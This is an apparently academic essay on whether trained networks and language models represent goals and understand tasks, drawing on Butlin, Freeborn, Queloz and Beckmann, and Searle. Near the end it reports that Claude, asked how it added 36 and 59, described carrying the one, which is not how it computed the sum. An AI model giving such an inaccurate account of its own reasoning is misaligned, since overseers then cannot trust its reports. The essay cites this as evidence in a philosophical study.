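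On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on what it was selected to do. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. On one such theory, the state therefore represents small, dark, moving objects. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to do what it was selected for, just as a heart can fail to pump. In a network, training could play the role of natural selection. Training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this difference does not matter, because both processes make clear what counts as normal and abnormal performance.

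In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) asks what a state must do to be worth calling a representation. A gun's firing pin moves when somebody pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round. The pin carries information about the trigger and has effects because of it, but we can explain everything it does without saying that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks the same is true of many states scientists call detectors. A map passes his test because a walker finds the way by using relations on the paper in place of relations on the ground.

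Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts with an outcome that the system produces robustly, across varied conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise. He then asks which correlations and structural matches between internal states and the world explain how the system achieves that outcome. For an agent trained to play Breakout, the outcome is hitting bricks, which training has stabilised. If the agent keeps the ball in play because an internal state varies with the ball's position, the state represents that position. The state may also vary with the screen's total brightness, but it doesn't represent brightness, because that correlation explains none of the agent's success.

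### Describing and directing

The examples so far are all states that represent how things are. A goal representation has to stand for something the agent is to bring about, which may not exist yet. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's doesn't match, the shopper has made a mistake. The detective's list has descriptive content and the shopper's has directive content.

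Reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, usually keeps the description of a situation separate from the directive about what to achieve. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of an agent learning chess. Its designers typically provide a description of the position, which covers where the pieces are, whose turn it is and whether the king has moved. They separately provide a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward is the directive, and it may have no counterpart in the finished agent.

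Amir and colleagues themselves doubt that this split fits minds. They argue that what an agent distinguishes depends on what it wants. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there alike, but if she also wants coffee, she has to separate the routes that pass a café from those that don't. They propose that description and goal emerge together from preferences over possible experiences. This is a theoretical proposal, but if it is right about learned agents, researchers who look for a separate goal state may not find one, because the goal would show up in which differences the agent registers and which it ignores.

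### Three candidates in a trained agent

A value estimate is the easiest candidate to find, since DQN computes one for every available action. It carries information about future reward, and training adjusted it to do so. On informational and teleosemantic theories, it may therefore well represent how much reward is coming. A set of estimates also has some structure, because their order can match the order of the actions from worst to best. But this does not make an estimate represent an outcome to be brought about. An estimate of 5 could come from a half-dug tunnel in Breakout or an approaching submarine in Seaquest, and the number alone does not show which.

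The estimate does direct action, since the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that some simple representations describe and direct at once. A hen's food call, for example, means both that there is food and that her chicks should come. A teleosemanticist could likewise take a high estimate to mean roughly "this action brings reward, so take it". The estimate would then have directive content about the next action, but that is still less than having the goal of getting the ball behind the wall.

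Suppose next that a chess network contains a detector that becomes active when the opponent is checkmated. On an informational theory, the detector represents checkmate. On a teleosemantic theory, it does so if training preserved it because it detected checkmate. A single on-off state has too little structure to count as a map, and on Ramsey's view it seems only to pass on a cause, like the firing pin in a gun. Even the theories that count it as a representation make it a descriptive one, because it indicates that the game is already won, when the network has nothing left to do.

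In a program that plans, the same detector could steer play towards checkmate before any checkmate has occurred. The program would simulate sequences of moves, apply the detector to each simulated position and play the first move of a sequence that triggers it. Teleosemanticists and Shea could then give the detector a directive role. Ramsey could accept the simulated positions as stand-ins for real ones, with the detector marking the one to aim for. So whether the detector helps to represent a goal depends on how the rest of the program uses it.

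The strongest candidate for an internal goal representation is a state that stands for a target and can be swapped for a state that stands for another. Suppose a maze agent has an internal state that normally stands for a red key. When researchers change only this state, to the one for a blue key, the agent heads for the blue key. Researchers have looked for states of this kind in trained networks. On a teleosemantic theory, the new state represents getting the blue key if training preserved such states because they led the agent to the things they stand for. Shea's account gives a similar result. On a structural theory, the state counts as a representation if the target is a place on an internal map that the agent uses to find its way. The state could also pass Ramsey's test if it guides the agent by standing in for the key.

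The state for the blue key is the candidate that most resembles a goal, but a purely informational theory explains it poorly. The state can be active when the blue key is far away or absent from the maze. At best, it correlates with where the agent will end up, and even that correlation would fail for an agent that never reached its target. Informational theories suit descriptive content, but they must be combined with another theory to explain directive content.

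Swapping the target doesn't establish that the state represents the goal either, because the state might only switch between two stored routines, one that follows red pixels and one that follows blue. A lever that sends a train to either of two stations changes where the train ends up, but it doesn't represent a station in any interesting sense. To rule out a mere switch, researchers need to know whether the state works in combinations that were absent from training.

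### How goals combine

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) identify two marks of goals. The first is that goals control rational behaviour. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston Marathon devises a training plan, eats well, doesn't skip practice and turns up at the starting line. This separates goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational.

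The second mark is that goals are compositional, meaning they combine systematically with other goals and with knowledge. If the runner also wants to avoid injury, she still goes on practice runs but lengthens them gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she starts to stretch. Experiments that make an outcome worthless or move it rely on this property to separate goals from habits. Abel and Ho don't offer the two marks as necessary and sufficient conditions, so an agent that lacks one might still have a goal of some kind.

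Combining goals is different from combining the behaviour they produce. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the two best paths might take it straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that combined the goals first would plan a route to all three.

The same difficulty affects value estimates. Suppose a rat reaches a fork. The left passage leads to a second fork, where it can have a large blue cheese or a large pink cheese but not both. The right passage leads to a small cheese of each colour. A large cheese is worth 10 and a small one 6. For a rat that wants only blue cheese, going left is worth 10 and going right 6, and the figures are the same for a rat that wants only pink. Adding the two sets of estimates gives

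left: 10 + 10 = 20, right: 6 + 6 = 12.

A rat that wants both colours should go right, where it can get 12, because it can get only 10 on the left. The estimates for the left passage can't be added to find its value for both colours, because each assumed a different turn at the second fork. The rewards can be added, but the agent then has to work out new values from the total. An agent like DQN, which has only its finished estimates, would generally need more training to pursue the combined goal.

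Abel and Ho treat rewards as the syntax of a goal, like the words of a sentence, and preferences among policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Multiplying every reward by ten and adding three doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the new numbers express the same goal. Some goals can't be expressed by rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that certain divisions of policies into good and bad have no matching reward function of this kind.

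Looking only for an internal copy of a simple reward function could miss a goal that the agent has. For example, a driver might have to keep to the same side on two roads, whether left or right. On the second road, the side she chose on the first has to earn more than the other side, so no fixed pair of rewards for the second road can work. An agent could still follow the rule by remembering which side it chose on the first road.

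### A goal without a state that names it

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) describes how DQN could have a goal even if none of the three candidates represents one. He starts from Dretske's account of action. A bird that eats red pellets and finds them palatable learns to peck at them. It already had a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and learning connects this state to pecking because the state correlates with the pellets. For Dretske, the state comes to represent red pellets through this learning, and the pecking is an action.

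Butlin objects that this counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas using internal patterns that correlate with pandas. It satisfies Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin also requires an agent to be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode. AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas DQN's actions affect what it sees next. DQN's learning rule also credits a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible.

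On Butlin's account, an agent has a goal only if it has a history of learning or selection of this kind. The goal sets a standard by which the agent's behaviour succeeds or fails, but the conditions just described don't require an internal state that represents the goal. An awkward consequence is that if somebody typed in random weights that happened to match DQN's exactly, the two networks would play identically, but only the trained one would have a goal. History here determines what would count as a mistake, not what either network will do next. Block's judgement about his machine, by contrast, would be the same whatever the machine's history.

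In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin distinguishes this minimal agency from a more demanding kind. He argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions can act in a way that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". DQN doesn't search forward, so it has at most the minimal kind. The chess program that applied its checkmate detector to imagined positions could have both kinds.

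### Language models as a test case

Goldstein and Levinstein apply the theories of representation to language models and find the case for representation much stronger than the case for beliefs and desires. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules. Probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activity, could recover the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%, and changing the model's internal state changed its moves. Goldstein and Levinstein take these findings as evidence that the model's states carry information and have the kind of effects that the theories require.

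As evidence of structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, a text-only model, was given numerical codes for one range of colours and could then predict the codes for others. They argue that training meets the teleosemantic condition. Fodor further requires that representations take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and they cite evidence of world models to meet this requirement. They acknowledge that the results are mixed, including evidence that Othello-GPT relies on many narrow rules.

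Even if Othello-GPT does represent the board, that representation is descriptive. The model was trained to predict moves in game transcripts, and it learned to give legal moves high probability. The same representation could serve a player trying to win, a player trying to lose or a referee, so finding it in the model doesn't show that the model has the goal of winning.

To judge whether a model has goals, Goldstein and Levinstein look for stable dispositions to act. They cite a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. More recent coding agents break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. This behaviour is easier to describe in terms of goals than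 a single choice about money.

Goldstein and Levinstein still judge the evidence inconclusive. They see instability as the most serious problem, since a slight change in a prompt's wording can produce quite different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, so the agent in one conversation may want to win at chess while the agent in another does not. Another is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. Both replies could reconcile almost any inconsistency with the claim that the model has goals, so they need independent support, for example from tests of whether a plan in a game stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

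They also mention that a coding agent's goals come from the user's instructions. This seems a weaker objection, because the child whose brother told her to get the ball behind the wall still has that goal. The test is whether the instruction produces a state that keeps guiding her when the situation changes. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to settle such questions, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a language model.

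### Where the content comes from

Interpretationists can reply that interpreting an agent's internal states still depends on its behaviour. Researchers label a state "blue key" because the agent goes to the blue key when that state is active. If the agent went to the door instead, they would change the label to "door". On this view, internal states get their content from the behaviour they help to explain, and a goal representation is a further detail about how an agent produces behaviour that we can predict by attributing goals to it. Dennett's chess program, which "thinks it should get its queen out early" although it has no line of code to that effect, suggests that some agents produce such behaviour without a goal representation.

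Representationalists can accept much of this. Teleosemanticists and Shea already explain a state's content by appeal to behaviour, though mainly behaviour that succeeded during training or evolution. But this doesn't imply that having the state consists only in behaving a certain way. What the marks on a map mean may depend on how people use maps, but a walker can find her way to the village without having one. Similarly, a program that looks up moves in a tablebase and one that plans towards checkmate might play the same moves from the same position. Changing the planner's goal would redirect its whole game, but changing any single entry in the tablebase would not.

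The two views can also disagree about an agent whose goals conflict. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that instrumentalists about representation, who think attributing representations is justified by its usefulness, are committed to some coherence in what the system does, and that realists are not. Suppose a fault in the maze agent swaps its target between the red key and the blue key every two steps. The agent always works out the best route to its current target, but it moves back and forth and reaches neither key. A realist can say that the agent represents one goal after another and keeps abandoning them. An interpretationist who watches the whole run will find no single goal that predicts the agent's behaviour well. She could attribute a new goal every two steps, but two steps are too few to show which key the agent is after, unless she already knows about its internal state.

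## What theories of understanding require beyond having a goal

The child whose brother told her to get the ball behind the wall has a goal but may not understand why it works. The same can happen in chess. Suppose the black king is on the far row of the board, behind three of its own pawns, and a coach tells a beginner to move her rook to that row. She does, and it is checkmate, because the rook attacks along the row and the pawns fill the squares in front of the king. If she doesn't see that the pawns matter, she may play the same move in her next game when one of them has moved forward a square, and the king will escape to the square that pawn left.

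A learned agent could have a goal without understanding why its actions achieve it. Suppose a chess network has an internal state that represents checkmate and steers its moves, which is all that representationalists require for having a goal. The network might still choose a rook move that gives checkmate only because training gave a high value to positions that look similar. It need not represent that the king's own pawns block its escape.

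Philosophers usually describe this gap as one between knowing why and understanding why. A child may know that faulty wiring caused a fire, because an adult told her so, without being able to explain how wiring starts fires. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this standard example to introduce a logic of understanding. The logic grew out of the idea that ordinary understanding takes two explanations, one of the event and another of why that explanation works. In symbols, an agent understands why φ if there are explanations t₁ and t₂ such that

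K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)),

where K means that the agent knows what follows, and t : φ means that t explains φ. If φ is the checkmate, t₁ could be that the pawns hem the king in, and t₂ that a king may not move onto a square that one of its own pieces occupies. A coach who mentioned only the pawns would have given the beginner t₁ without t₂. Wei also adds levels, because people can understand something more or less well. The lowest level is simply knowing why. Above it come everyday understanding, a typical scientist's understanding and an ideal that works as a limit.

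### A box in the corner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. Suppose that a network, trained only by reward for getting boxes onto targets, solves most new levels. In one level, a box stands near the top left corner and its target lies further along the top wall. The network avoids pushing the box into the corner, which would lose the level. A player has to stand behind a box to push it, and walls would block both places from which the player could push the box back out.

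For Jonathan Kvanvig, Catherine Elgin and Stephen Grimm, understanding means grasping how things are connected. A Sokoban player might memorise that a box pushed into a corner is lost, that walls are solid and that players can't pull boxes. She understands why the box is lost when she sees that the first fact follows from the other two. Similarly, a network would need more than separate internal states for "wall", "box" and "lost box", because the state for "lost box" would have to depend on the other two in the right way. These philosophers developed the idea for people, and it is hard to say what would count as grasping in a network. If one internal state reliably activates another, the network may grasp the connection, or the two states may merely be linked.

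James Woodward and Michael Strevens give a more definite condition. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, summarise causal accounts like theirs as requiring a grasp of what would happen if things were different, and of the factors on which an outcome depends. Correlations aren't enough. Suppose corners in the training levels always had a dark floor. The probability that a box is lost, given that it stands on a dark square, would then be high. But if somebody painted an ordinary square dark, a box on it would be no worse off. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, expresses this difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the Sokoban case it would read

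P(lost | dark floor) ≠ P(lost | do(dark floor)),

where "do" means that somebody has intervened to bring the condition about.

An experimenter could test the network by altering the walls. Removing only the wall square to the left of the cornered box doesn't help, because the box blocks the only way to the gap. If she also removes the wall square directly below the gap, the player can walk round behind the box and push it along the top wall to its target. A network that responds to what makes the corner fatal should treat it as fatal after the first change and safe after both. A network that has only learned to avoid boxes with wall on two sides will wrongly treat the corner as safe after the first change.

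Alison Hills and Henk de Regt describe understanding as a set of abilities. For Hills, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. De Regt emphasises the ability to see roughly what a theory predicts without doing the exact calculation. The Sokoban network may be able to apply what it has learned to a new room, but it outputs only moves, so it can't explain anything or follow an explanation. Either it fails Hills's test or the test needs a version for agents without language.

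Philip Kitcher holds that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of reasoning, which leaves fewer facts that people must simply accept. Daniel Wilkenfeld similarly treats understanding as compression, which means having a compact representation from which one can recover useful information. In Sokoban, a box can't reach a target once it is in a corner that isn't a target, or against an unbroken wall with no target along it. Two boxes side by side against a wall can't be moved. A player could learn these as separate warnings, or derive them all from the single rule that a push needs a free square in front of the box and room for the player behind it.

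Freeborn puts Dennett's test for a real pattern into a formula. A hypothesis H compresses a set of data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L is the length of the shortest description and L(D | H) covers whatever the hypothesis leaves out, such as the wrong dots in Dennett's pictures. Freeborn adds that compression isn't enough, because a rule about dark floors could compress the training levels just as well and fail everywhere else.

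### Truth, explanation and awareness

The accounts also differ over whether understanding has to be true. In their earlier paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) call it a central tenet of the literature that understanding relies on connections that hold in the actual world. Strevens likewise requires a correct explanation. Elgin, a prominent dissenter, argues that theories which are false but "true enough" can provide understanding. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points, yet it helps physicists understand gases. Freeborn requires only that an agent's model be adequate for its purpose. If the Sokoban network treats each box as though it were alone in the room, and this works whenever the other boxes are far away, Freeborn and Elgin could count it as partial understanding, which would be harder to do under a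 strict truth requirement.

Strevens's slogan is "No understanding without explanation", but grasping an explanation is different from being able to state one. Hills requires the more demanding ability to put the explanation into words. Freeborn requires neither words nor explicit reasoning, and counts it as tacit understanding when a chess grandmaster recognises patterns she couldn't fully describe, or when a physicist catches a ball without using Newton's equations. This seems right for games, where many strong players explain their moves badly. But it makes understanding harder to detect, because we can't test for it just by asking for an explanation.

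None of these accounts lists awareness as a separate condition, and Freeborn explicitly leaves it out. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, however, holds that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. The word "grasp" may also imply awareness. If grasping a connection means having the experience of things falling into place, then a Sokoban network understands only if it has experiences, and no test of its play or internal workings described so far would show whether it does.

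### Checking every domino

Some AI researchers take a world model as evidence of human-like understanding, but Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that having one isn't enough. They offer cases in which someone could have a complete world model and still not understand, though they don't deny that AI systems can understand.

One case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people aren't satisfied once they have checked that every step of a proof is correct, because they also want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime number which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime p, the proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) with

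x² + 4yz = p.

When p is 13, the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A complicated rule sorts the triples into pairs and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs triples, and because their number is odd, it must leave a triple over too. In that triple, y equals z. Here it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2². A reader can check every line, including the complicated rule, and still not know why anyone would think of these triples.

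Someone may picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. The philosopher Karl Popper held that this person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem. His point applies only loosely to a game-playing network, which has to choose moves but has no history of rival theories to know about.

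The domino computer, an example from Douglas Hofstadter, is easier to apply to games. Chains of spring-loaded dominoes fall and pop back up, passing signals around a network that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes at the start. If the network finds a divisor, a signal runs down one stretch of dominoes, and if not, a signal runs down another. Suppose an onlooker asks why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. The illuminating answer is that 641 is prime, but a world model that only tracks every domino would show just that its neighbours never fell, and that their neighbours didn't either.

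Gupta and Pruthi conclude that no amount of tracking dominoes can reveal this. But a world model could also simulate the dominoes from other starting points and correctly predict that the divisor stretch will fall for 642 and stay up for 643. It can therefore answer what-if questions, which gives it some of what Woodward asks for. However, it doesn't compress the pattern, because it has to run the whole cascade again for every number and never represents the fact that 641, 643 and 647 are all prime. Similarly, an observer who calculated every cell of Dennett's chess computer in the Game of Life would miss that it was playing chess. The domino case is therefore good support for the compression account, but weaker evidence against accounts based on what-if questions.

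A defender of world models could reply that the model should include a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states may contain anything, no case could count against the theory, because any understanding a model lacked could be added to it. This is a fair objection to the general claim that some world model will do, but not to a claim about a particular network. Researchers could look for an internal state that marks prime inputs, switch it, and see whether the network now predicts a signal down the other stretch. They might find no such state, so the claim is testable.

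In Sokoban, a box being lost corresponds to a number being prime. A program with a perfect simulation of boxes and walls could prove that the cornered box is lost by trying every sequence of moves and finding that none works. As with checking a proof line by line, the program could do this without noticing that corners and unbroken walls are dangerous for the same reason.

### Doing without the word

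Queloz and Beckmann argue that if we dropped the word "understanding" and described a network only by its mathematics and its success rate, people who have to decide whether to trust the system would reintroduce the distinction under another name. They imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling patient and tries to avoid all talk of what the model understands.

A complete mathematical description of a model doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust its diagnosis, because one exists whether the diagnosis is accurate or ludicrous. Nor can she tell from a score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark whether the model relied on shortcuts that will fail for this patient. She could ask how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which she doesn't yet know. So she has to ask what inside the model produces its answers. She might ask whether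 it responds to the factors that make a difference to the disease, whether its answers about symptoms and treatment fit together, or whether it has compressed its cases into a rule. Woodward, Kvanvig and Kitcher ask these questions about understanding.

The argument shows that success rates aren't enough and that a useful vocabulary has to distinguish different ways of getting the right answer. It is less clear that the concept it brings back is *understanding*. An engineer who asks whether a thermometer tracks temperature or merely happened to agree with it during the tests has to know what produces the reading, but she isn't asking whether the thermometer understands heat. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a thermometer does one thing, whereas the doctor needs to judge a system whose answers depend on many connected facts. They also claim only that a recognisable descendant of the concept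 returns, which someone who dislikes the word "understanding" could accept.

### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz start from the view that understanding is grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, each corresponding to a kind of internal structure.

1. Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that unites the different appearances of one thing.
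2. State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that match the facts, and in some cases updating them as the facts change.
3. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that captures the rule behind many facts.

Their main example of a feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and reached its strongest activity only for that bridge. When researchers set the feature's activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model's output identified the model as the bridge. Linking this feature to one for San Francisco would belong to the second tier.

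The clearest example of a principle is a small network that learned to add numbers on a dial. Freeborn repeated this experiment with a dial of 113 numbers, on which 110 + 5 comes to 2. He trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got nearly all of these right but kept failing on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to near perfection. When Nanda and colleagues analysed a similar network, they found that it represented numbers as angles on circles and added the angles. If the numbers go round a circle once, each step is 360/113 ≈ 3.186 degrees, so 110 lies at 350.4 degrees and 5 at 15.9. The sum is 366.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 6.4 degrees, the position of 2. The network used several circles because a single one doesn't distinguish the answer clearly enough.

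The chess beginner has conceptual understanding, because she recognises checkmate, and state-of-the-world understanding, because she knows where the pieces stand. She lacks the highest tier, principled understanding, because she has no principle that connects the pawns with the king's escape. A Sokoban network would have conceptual understanding if one internal state marked lost boxes wherever they were, and state-of-the-world understanding if it tracked where the boxes are now. For principled understanding, it would need a mechanism that uses the surrounding squares and the rule about pushing to work out whether a box is lost.

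### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's account is deliberately thin, so that it can apply to people, machines and organisations alike. An agent systematically understands some property of a system to the extent that:

1. part of the agent works as an adequate model of the system;
2. the model tracks the property without memorising it;
3. stable links connect the model to the system;
4. the agent can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

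For the Sokoban network, the property could be whether a level is still solvable. The links include whatever turns the picture of the warehouse into numbers and the network's output into moves. The fourth condition excludes knowledge that only an investigator can extract. If researchers can train a probe to read "solvable" from the network's activity, that is evidence that the information is there, but the network itself must use it to meet the condition.

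Freeborn proposes testing for memorising by changing a situation in a way that shouldn't matter and checking whether the agent's judgement stays about the same. A Sokoban level is solvable exactly when its mirror image is, so a network that judges only one of them correctly has probably learned something peculiar to the levels it has seen.

By this standard, Othello-GPT understands the state of the board. It still predicted legal moves when researchers left large parts of the game tree out of its training data. When they changed its internal state to represent positions that no legal game could reach, its predictions followed the altered board. It doesn't need to aim at winning to do this, whereas the chess beginner has a goal but doesn't understand how her move achieves it.

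Freeborn thinks that deep networks' understanding is usually real but fractured, in that they tend to rely on a patchwork of locally reliable rules with few connections between them. Training makes this likely because small improvements easily lead to patchworks, and once one works well enough, there is little pressure to replace it with something simpler. To illustrate a more unified understanding, Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's sightings of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky. The other had to fit an orbit, and it recovered an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. But Freeborn had built Kepler's assumption of an ellipse into the second system, so much of its unity came from its designer.

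A fractured Sokoban network might have one reliable mechanism for corners, another for unbroken walls and a third for pairs of boxes. An experimenter could look for the fractures by changing the rules so that the player can pull boxes, and retraining the network only on levels with corners. If the network had been using a single rule about pushing, it should start pushing boxes against unbroken walls more often too. If it had separate mechanisms, it would probably keep avoiding those pushes. Freeborn doesn't take fractures to show that understanding is absent, since much human understanding is also piecemeal.

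### Which mechanism wins

If a network has many mechanisms, it matters which of them determines the output. Queloz and Beckmann call language models "polyphonic" because many internal mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each word. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95.

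Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in terms of "sound circuitry", a set of internal states that match the parts of a domain that matter for a task and are connected so that they would reliably give the right result if the network used them. A model understands what it is doing in a given case when it has such circuitry, the case activates the circuitry correctly, and the circuitry controls the output. More than one set of mechanisms may qualify, and a model need not use the same one each time.

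A network can contain an accurate model of its domain without using it reliably. One network, trained to predict a taxi's turns in Manhattan, nearly always produced legal turns, but it sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when researchers forced detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the true street map. Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the network's activity. They traced the errors to a different mechanism, which marked the taxi's position on the map too weakly during unusual journeys. In other cases, a sound circuit is active but overridden. In one language model, mechanisms that reacted to implausible subject matter often outweighed a circuit that correctly judged whether an argument was logically valid.

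The same could happen in Sokoban. A network might have one mechanism that correctly marks a corner as fatal and another that simply favours moving boxes closer to their targets. In a crowded room, the cruder mechanism might control the move and push the box into the corner. An observer would conclude that the network didn't understand corners, even though its other mechanism had marked the corner correctly.

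Queloz and Beckmann separate the *depth* of understanding from its *hold*. Depth is the accuracy and generality of the model's sound circuitry, and hold is how reliably that circuitry is used correctly and determines what the model does. A network that plays Sokoban unevenly may have shallow understanding with a firm hold, or deep understanding with a weak hold. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal workings to tell which. In the first case, the network needs to learn more about Sokoban, while in the second it needs to make better use of what it has already learned.

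They also warn against drawing hasty conclusions from a network's internals. If researchers find the mechanism that marks lost boxes, and then find levels where it is inactive but the network still avoids corners, another sound mechanism may be at work. Finding a crude rule of thumb doesn't prove that understanding is absent either, because the rule may be one part of a reliable combination, like the rough estimate of 92.

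This account makes it hard to test understanding by asking for explanations. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, which isn't how it had done the sum. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and afterwards recognised that they don't rhyme. If engineers added a way for the Sokoban network to explain its moves in words, a good explanation of corners would therefore not show that the explanation guided those moves.

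Queloz and Beckmann's definition of understanding may be too generous. A pocket calculator has a mechanism that matches the structure of addition and controls every answer, so by their definition it seems to understand addition. They designed the definition to help decide when to trust neural networks, and a calculator adds very reliably. But someone who thinks a calculator doesn't understand addition will want a further condition, such as a grasp of how addition connects with counting.

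### What the Sokoban network would have to show

Some of these accounts define understanding by what an agent can do and others by how it does it, so they require different evidence.

| Account | What the network would need | Useful evidence | Could behaviour alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping connections | A judgement that a box is lost which depends on walls and the rule about pushing | Altering the internal state for a wall changes that judgement | Only in part |
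| What-if questions | Sensitivity to whatever makes a box lost | Its choices after one or two wall squares vanish | Largely, given enough varied changes |
| Abilities | Applying the reason to similar cases, and explaining it | Play in new rooms, and explanations | Yes for applying it, but this network can't explain |
| Compression or unification | One rule behind many kinds of lost box | Retraining on corners also changes its play near walls | Only in part |
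| Three tiers | The right features, links and general mechanism | Probes and causal interventions | No |
| Systematic understanding | A usable model that tracks solvability | Mirrored levels, and changes to internal states | Only in part |
| Polyphonic understanding | Sound mechanisms reliably in control | Tracing which mechanisms produce each move | No |

As with DQN, a Sokoban network that handles far more positions than its weights could store must be compressing somehow, but this doesn't show whether it uses one rule or many. When researchers can't examine the mechanisms, Queloz and Beckmann recommend behavioural tests. A good test changes some details that shouldn't affect the network's play and some that should, as in the levels with missing wall squares, and checks that the play changes only when it should.

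To test accounts of understanding that depend on internal organisation, researchers have to examine the network's internals. They have already read planned box movements from the activity of a trained Sokoban network, which is evidence about whether it plans. To show that it understands why a box pushed into a corner is stuck, they would also need to find out whether those plans depend on the player having room to stand behind the box.

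## The view that skilled play without meaning or stakes is not understanding

Suppose researchers trace every plan in the Sokoban network and find that each one depends on the player having room to stand behind the box. By the philosopher John Searle's argument, the network still wouldn't understand Sokoban. A person could do all its arithmetic with pencil and paper without knowing that it was about boxes, and a computer doing the same arithmetic has nothing that this person lacks. The argument applies even if the network plays perfectly, so no level of skill can refute it.

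### The Chinese room and the chess room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and he follows an English rule book to work out which characters to pass back, recognising them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and questions about it, or that he is handing back answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about an English story just as well, but he understands that story. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because by following the rules he runs the Chinese program perfectly and still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

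Searle denies only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he sees no reason to think a simulation of understanding would understand anything. He accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He even allows that something built from other materials might understand Chinese if it had the brain's power to produce understanding.

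Alan Turing came close to a chess version of the Chinese room in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that he described a "paper machine" for chess, a program in ordinary language that a person could follow without otherwise knowing how to play. Searle made the point explicit in a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which discussed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle* (2002), a critical blog post, quotes the passage, in which a man who can't play chess receives symbols, looks them up in a book and passes other symbols back. He wins his games, and the people outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess. Searle adds that the computer has no way to tell whether its symbols stand for chess moves, baseball plays or dance steps.

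Searle separates what understanding is from how anyone detects it. Some critics objected that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves equally well, we should say that it understands too. He replied that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand. But in an exchange with Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, he also argued that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence at all that it is conscious.

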